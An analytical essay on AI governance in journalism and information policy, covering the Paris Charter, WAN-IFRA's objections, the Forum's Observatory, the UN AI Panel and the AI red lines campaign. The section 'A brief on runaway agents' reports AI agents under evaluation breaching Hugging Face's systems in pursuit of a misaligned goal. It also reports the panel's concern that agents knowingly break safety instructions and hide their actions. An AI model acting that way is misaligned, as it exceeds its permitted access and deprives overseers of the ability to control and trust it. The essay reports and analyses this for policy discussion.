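Most of these duties fall on newsrooms that use AI. The tenth principle is about the firms that build it, but a charter for journalists can't compel those firms and can only advise rights holders to insist on such terms before letting anyone reuse their work. In 2018, the Commission had put the duties on whoever built and ran the system. RSF has made its demands of AI developers elsewhere. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, called for "concrete measures for stronger regulation", according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*.

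### Old principles, new addressee

The charter's third principle requires evaluation before use, which makes it stricter about timing than the Declaration's inspection clause. It also supplies a standard, the core values of journalistic ethics, and requires that journalism support groups be involved. Like the Commission, the committee didn't name an evaluator, set a test or decide who would pay. It also gave the duty to news outlets, the party with the least access. A local newspaper that rents a language model from a large company can't open it to an inspector the way Facebook can open its own ranking code.

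The two texts complement each other on traceability. The Commission wanted platforms to let people learn where an item came from, and the charter calls for outlets to attach that information. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, welcomed the charter and pointed to labels it had already created for AI-made images and video. These labels help readers on social media only if the platforms display them.

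The charter's principle on recommendations is the closest to what the Commission proposed. In 2018 the Commission asked platforms to promote diverse ideas and let users choose how to sort them. The 2023 committee asked the same of outlets that personalise their own sites and apps. It also wanted readers to be able to turn personalisation off where possible, as Access Now had suggested for platforms. Much less is at stake with news outlets, though, because a newspaper's app selects from articles its editors have already approved, while Facebook's feed selects from nearly everything its users post.

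### WAN-IFRA's refusal

WAN-IFRA, the publishers' association that had given Ressa its Golden Pen in 2018, took part in drafting the charter but declined to endorse it. It generally welcomed the ten points but objected to prior independent evaluation. Its chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, called the prospects of that principle "unrealistic" and said that publishers, who are legally responsible for what they publish, should choose their own tools and safeguards rather than leave the decision to "an undetermined external body". Martha Ramos, president of the World Editors Forum and WAN-IFRA's representative in the drafting, added that AI was changing too fast for prior evaluation and that such evaluation could interfere with companies' internal policies. WAN-IFRA reaffirmed its support for the Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence, which publishers had agreed among themselves.

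Other publishers disagreed. The supporters listed by the European Journalism Centre, EJC, include ENPA, which represents European news publishers.

Ramos had a point about speed. If a developer updates its model a month after the evaluation, the result may no longer apply. Evaluators also had little to work with. *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism* (2024), a position paper that appeared four months after the charter, still called on researchers and journalists to develop suitable methods. In June 2024, RSF, which had convened the charter, asked the EU in *AI and the Right to Information* to fund independent evaluation of AI systems used in news. But an outside group could test a single newsroom tool instead of a whole model. For example, it could run a translation tool on 200 old articles, count the errors and repeat the test after each update.

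Peyrègne's argument about control is harder to answer, even though platforms make a similar one when they resist inspection. Newspapers have a better reason than Facebook to keep outsiders away from their tools, since a government could use an approval body to punish a critical newsroom. The risk would be much smaller if evaluators published their findings and let editors decide which tools to use. Under the charter, systems "should undergo" evaluation, but it is unclear whether a bad result would bar a tool.

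Ressa, Deloire, Russell and three other committee members defended the charter in the Taipei Times in January 2024. They argued that economic competition should not determine how fast newsrooms adopt AI. They said societies had restrained technology for ethical reasons before, through the ban on human cloning, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and drug safety controls. They wanted human judgement to stay central because "each automated decision is a missed opportunity" to exercise it. They also expected chatbots to become a main way people get news, so they argued that publishers should demand both money and guarantees of quality and pluralism from AI companies.

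The six mentioned that the discussions had revealed differences, after 700 comments and an international consultation, but they did not discuss prior evaluation or WAN-IFRA's refusal. Yet drug safety was their best argument for prior evaluation, because regulators test medicines before anyone sells them. The comparison also supports placing the requirement on AI developers rather than newsrooms, since manufacturers have to prove that a drug is safe and pharmacies are not expected to arrange their own trials.

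### The charter in use

Few newsrooms have visibly adopted the charter. The clearest case is Les Surligneurs, a French site that checks the legal accuracy of public statements. Its *Charte sur les usages de l'IA* (2025) repeated the ten principles almost word for word, including independent evaluation, and gave the site six months to comply.

Many more outlets follow similar rules, but that isn't evidence that the charter influenced them. *Policies in Parallel* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared the AI policies of 52 news organisations and found them converging on transparency and human supervision. Its first version appeared in September 2023, two months before the charter. Fabrice Fries, chairman of the news agency AFP, told Chen (2026), in *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*, that AI may assist AFP's journalists but may not generate content. He did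 not cite the charter, and AFP's rule is stricter, since the charter allows synthetic material if outlets identify it.

Part of the fifth principle is now law in the EU. According to MJRC's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), a rule on disclosing AI-generated text published to inform the public has applied since 2 August 2026. Outlets that review such text and take editorial responsibility for it need not label it, so the charter is still stricter. Publishers have also organised over payment, the subject of the tenth principle. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that more than 40 new members had joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI firms use and pay for news.

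Prior evaluation of AI tools has made the least progress. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a 2026 review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation that covers 30 studies, found that newsroom policies rarely cover buying AI tools and include little about checking those that outside companies supply. One of the studies examined the terms of service of 16 tools and found that most let the developer change the terms without notice. A newsroom using such a tool would struggle to demand an evaluation.

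No AI tool appears to have a published independent evaluation under the charter. The closest equivalent is the testing of Spinoza, a research tool for journalists covering climate change that RSF built with an association of French newspapers. According to RSF's *SpinozIA* (2025), the tool searches separate collections of scientific reports, laws and more than 28,000 press articles, summarises what it finds in each, then combines the summaries and points out where they disagree. Every answer links to its sources. If the collections don't contain an answer, the tool is supposed to indicate that.

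Journalists from the partner newsrooms tried Spinoza and had its instructions rewritten. The first testers said it worked but gave them too little new or local information. RSF reported that invented answers were rare, without giving an error rate. The testing was useful, but it was not the independent evaluation that RSF's charter requires, because the testers' employers had supplied the articles and RSF had built the tool. RSF recommended that newsrooms developing extensions of Spinoza share them so third parties could audit them.

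## Expert panels and red lines: from the Forum's Observatory to the United Nations

The Declaration's inspection clause named no inspector, and the Commission ended the document by asking for one, an international group of experts that could investigate practices across the information space. The group's mandate and funding would keep it independent of both companies and governments. In a passage quoted in the Commission's release, the members wrote that accountability would require "continuous expert participation".

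Two later bodies carry out parts of this proposal, though neither can make a company open its records. The Forum's Observatory, which Ressa helped plan, reviews research on the information space, and the UN AI Panel, which she co-chairs, reviews research on AI.

### A climate panel for information

In 2022 the Forum asked eight people to plan the Observatory. Shoshana Zuboff and Angel Gurría, a former secretary-general of the OECD, chaired the group, and Ressa was one of the other six. In his introduction to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Observatory on Information and Democracy Feasibility Study* (2022), Christophe Deloire, the Forum's chair, thanked her and called her "one of the main actors of this initiative since day one". People are generous in acknowledgements, and he did not specify what she had done, but the remark is good evidence that he saw her as more than a famous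 signatory.

Ideas also passed from Ressa to the Forum. In her own introduction, Zuboff quoted the ten-point plan that Ressa and Muratov had published that month, but credited it to the Nobel committee.

The planners wanted the Observatory to take questions from governments, campaigners and companies and put them to researchers. It would publish a synthesis of existing research every two years. It would also rate each technology company on how well its algorithms complied with democratic principles.

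Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body for which thousands of scientists volunteer to assess published climate research. The comparison works for synthesis, since research on platforms is abundant and scattered across many disciplines, but it works less well for access to data. Climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without an oil company's permission, whereas technology companies control most of the data that platform researchers need.

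The planners postponed the rating agency, which would have come closest to what the Commission proposed in 2018, because they wrote that they had neither the means nor the data. They would have needed clear explanations of the algorithms, access to large amounts of company data and staff able to audit it. They still tentatively scheduled a first trial of the scoring criteria for the winter of 2023–24, but no ratings appear to have followed.

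The ratings were supposed to push companies towards openness, but the Observatory could not produce them until the companies opened up. A law could force them to do so, and the EU's rules on data access for vetted researchers may eventually give the Observatory some of the access it lacked.

The planners also relaxed the Commission's demand for independence. They expected money from governments, international organisations, foundations and crowdfunding. Governments would comment on drafts, and an advisory group that included governments and companies would suggest topics. A separate steering committee, appointed by the Forum's board, would choose the topics and approve the reports.

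### What the first synthesis found

The Observatory published its first synthesis, by Mansell and colleagues, early in 2025. They screened more than 3,000 works and cited 1,664, mostly academic. They set out to describe the state of research and made no specific recommendations.

Their findings on misinformation and polarisation were mixed. Some studies detected no direct effect on polarisation or voting, while others found that people became more likely to believe stories favouring their preferred candidate. Partisan echo chambers, in which people hear mainly from their own side, were smaller in some studies than participants in policy debates assume, and personalised feeds did not fully explain them. Mansell and colleagues treated the harms of misinformation as both a symptom of wider social changes and an amplifier of them.

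If that is right, a platform could fix its curation algorithm and still leave much of the underlying discord and distrust in place. The Forum on Information and Democracy drew a similar lesson in *The Observatory on Information and Democracy presents the first global assessment*, warning against relying solely on "algorithmic fixes", content moderation or media literacy. An experiment during the 2020 US election supports the warning. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that using a chronological feed for three months reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but did not measurably change how polarised they were. The researchers needed Meta's cooperation to run the experiment.

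This is awkward for Ressa, who had argued in her 2020 foreword that lies spread by algorithms were destroying democracy, but it doesn't refute her. Most of the research came from the United States and other Western countries, and only 22.5 per cent of the works cited came from outside the Global North. Many studies were short and covered few platforms, partly because the companies withheld data. A three-month experiment on American users can't show what years of organised trolling did in the Philippines.

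The gaps in the evidence are a reason to inspect platforms, and Mansell and colleagues found that the literature strongly emphasizes independent audits. But supporters of inspection can't assume the missing data would prove them right.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

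The members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, leaving out military uses. They produce an annual report and may also write shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Their work should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and they can't set or enforce rules.

The United States objected even to this limited panel, two of whose 40 members are American. Euronews (2026) reported that the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Her objection would be stronger against a regulator than against a group that can only assess research.

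The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, after three months' work. Much of it concerns subjects far from Ressa's journalism, such as computing power, jobs and cybersecurity. But the members also discussed information at length, and warned of three effects of AI-generated content:

- People may gradually lose the shared ability to tell truth from falsehood, which the members called epistemic erosion.
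- Anyone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.
- Someone can generate thousands of apparently independent comments to suggest public agreement that does not exist. The members called this synthetic consensus.

The last of these is a cheaper version of the fake-account networks that Rappler exposed in 2016. A language model can write a different comment for every account, which makes such a network harder to spot.

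The members also worried about private conversations with chatbots. They cited research in which extra training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and careful instructions added a further 27 per cent. Reviewers rated 15 to 40 per cent of the claims made by models tuned this way as probable misinformation, but false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. In one laboratory experiment, a model tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. A real campaign would probably produce smaller shifts, because voters hear from both sides and can stop listening.

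The members concluded from this that the most urgent change was "from content moderation to system architecture". Ressa had made much the same argument in her Nobel lecture, and the Commission had written in 2018 about the "architectures" of communication. But the members wrote the report together and did not attribute the passage to her. The two discussions of information don't mention the Commission or the Forum in their text. A list of existing venues where developers, governments and scientists can talk includes AI summits, standards bodies and the OECD, but not the Partnership.

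The conclusion is also more certain than the evidence justifies. The members said that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society, such as epistemic erosion, "remains poorly understood", and they listed it among the gaps in research. Mansell and colleagues had encountered much the same problem with social media.

### A brief on runaway agents

On 21 September 2026 the members published their first brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents, systems that can plan and act on their own, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were under evaluation at OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory. The agents had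 a goal their developers did not intend (a misaligned goal), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to.

The members thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take the uncertainty as reassurance. They looked to aviation and medicine for remedies, because people in those fields report incidents and outsiders examine them.

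If the Commission's experts had existed and covered AI, they could have demanded OpenAI's records of the instructions given to the agents in the brief, and of what the company's staff saw and when. The UN AI Panel has no such power to investigate and must rely on published evidence and what companies volunteer.

### How independent is it?

| | The Commission's 2018 proposal | The Observatory, as planned | The UN AI Panel |
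|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Practices in the information space | Research on the information space | Research on non-military AI |
| Governments | Independent in mandate and funding | May give money and comment on drafts | Appoint the members and give money, but do not approve findings |
| Companies | Independent in mandate and funding | May suggest topics | Their employees may be members, but must disclose their interests |
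| Power to investigate | Yes | No | No |

On paper, the members are well protected from governments. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review their findings. The staff who help draft the reports answer to the members on content.

Protection from companies is weaker. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, whose products the members assess. An industry expert knows things that outsiders don't, and one person can't control a group of 40. But the Commission wanted independence to come from the group's mandate and funding, whereas the UN relies on members to disclose their conflicts of interest, which helps the public only if it can see the disclosures.

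The July report thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. Omidyar Network also invested in Rappler in 2015 and donated its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018. Four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links show why the Commission mentioned funding as well as mandate, but they do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI.

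### Who is missing from the definition?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio found a different weakness in the July report, which defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and "are designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024, and the UN AI Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives.

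Salvaggio argued that a definition that omits developers makes it harder to hold them responsible, and that governments will copy the wording into policy. He blamed the wording on the influence of Bengio, who warns about systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. His claim about Bengio is conjecture, since 40 people agreed on the report and it does not identify who drafted the definition.

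The members discussed human choices elsewhere. They wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and Salvaggio praised a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Humans also appear just after the definition, but as the source of the texts and images from which models learn. His criticism still matters because a definition is quoted more widely than the text around it. The Commission avoided the problem in 2018 by addressing its clauses to the entities that create the means of communication, which made clear who held each duty. The members could do the same by adding a few words about who designs a system and sets its objectives.

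### Bans as well as disclosure

On 22 September 2025, before the UN AI Panel had any members, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. The signatories included Bengio, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Joseph Stiglitz, who had sat on the Commission with Ressa. Three research and policy groups organised the campaign, and neither the Forum nor Reporters Without Borders was among them.

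The organisers wanted binding prohibitions with enforcement, and named engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation and loss of human control among the dangers. Their announcement left the exact list to governments. They cited international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Ressa and her co-authors had also used the cloning precedent to defend the Paris Charter.

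Like the ten-point plan's ban on surveillance advertising, a red line goes further than the transparency the Commission asked for. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that poses as a voter's neighbour and argues for a candidate. Under a transparency rule, the company could keep using the chatbot as long as it disclosed what the chatbot is, how it chooses its targets and who pays for it. A ban on AI systems that pose as people would require the company to stop even if it disclosed all of this.

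Disclosure suits harms that build up slowly, because the public can see what is happening and demand changes. It does little against an engineered pandemic, where the damage may be irreversible before anyone reads the report. But a ban needs a clear boundary, such as whether a chatbot posed as a human, which inspectors can establish. A ban on "disinformation" would require somebody to decide what is true, and governments could abuse the ban in the way that critics of the Philippines' House Bill 9465 fear.

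The 1972 convention banning biological weapons created no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining. The later ban on chemical weapons came with an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose former director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, supports the campaign on AI. Red lines on AI would therefore need investigators like those the Commission wanted in 2018, with access to AI laboratories as well as platforms.

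By early December 2026, governments appeared to have reached no such agreement. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN AI Panel presents its reports, met in Geneva in July, but it has no power to regulate and will not meet again until 2027. American opposition to a UN role makes a binding agreement there unlikely any time soon.

### Ressa's change of tone

When Ressa announced the red lines in 2025, she warned of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations". A year later, she asked people to speak more carefully. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, a reporter asked UN AI Panel members about recent predictions that AI would wipe out humanity, including one by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. Hürriyet Daily News reported their answers in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

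Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either threatens everyone's existence or hardly matters, and said the truth was "far more nuanced and sophisticated". Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly infer, and to discuss how severe the risks might be. The three differed more in emphasis than in substance. Barral stressed the drawbacks of frightening people, while Bengio did not want caution about language to exclude severe risks from the discussion.

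Ressa's remarks are compatible with her support for red lines, since one can want a ban on the worst uses of AI without believing that the end is near. Her new position may also explain the change of tone. She now co-chairs a group that must not recommend policies, and governments that dislike its findings could point to the bans she has campaigned for. Her quoted words in the 2025 announcement and the report of the New York event do not mention the Commission or the Forum, but both quote her only briefly, so the omission proves little.
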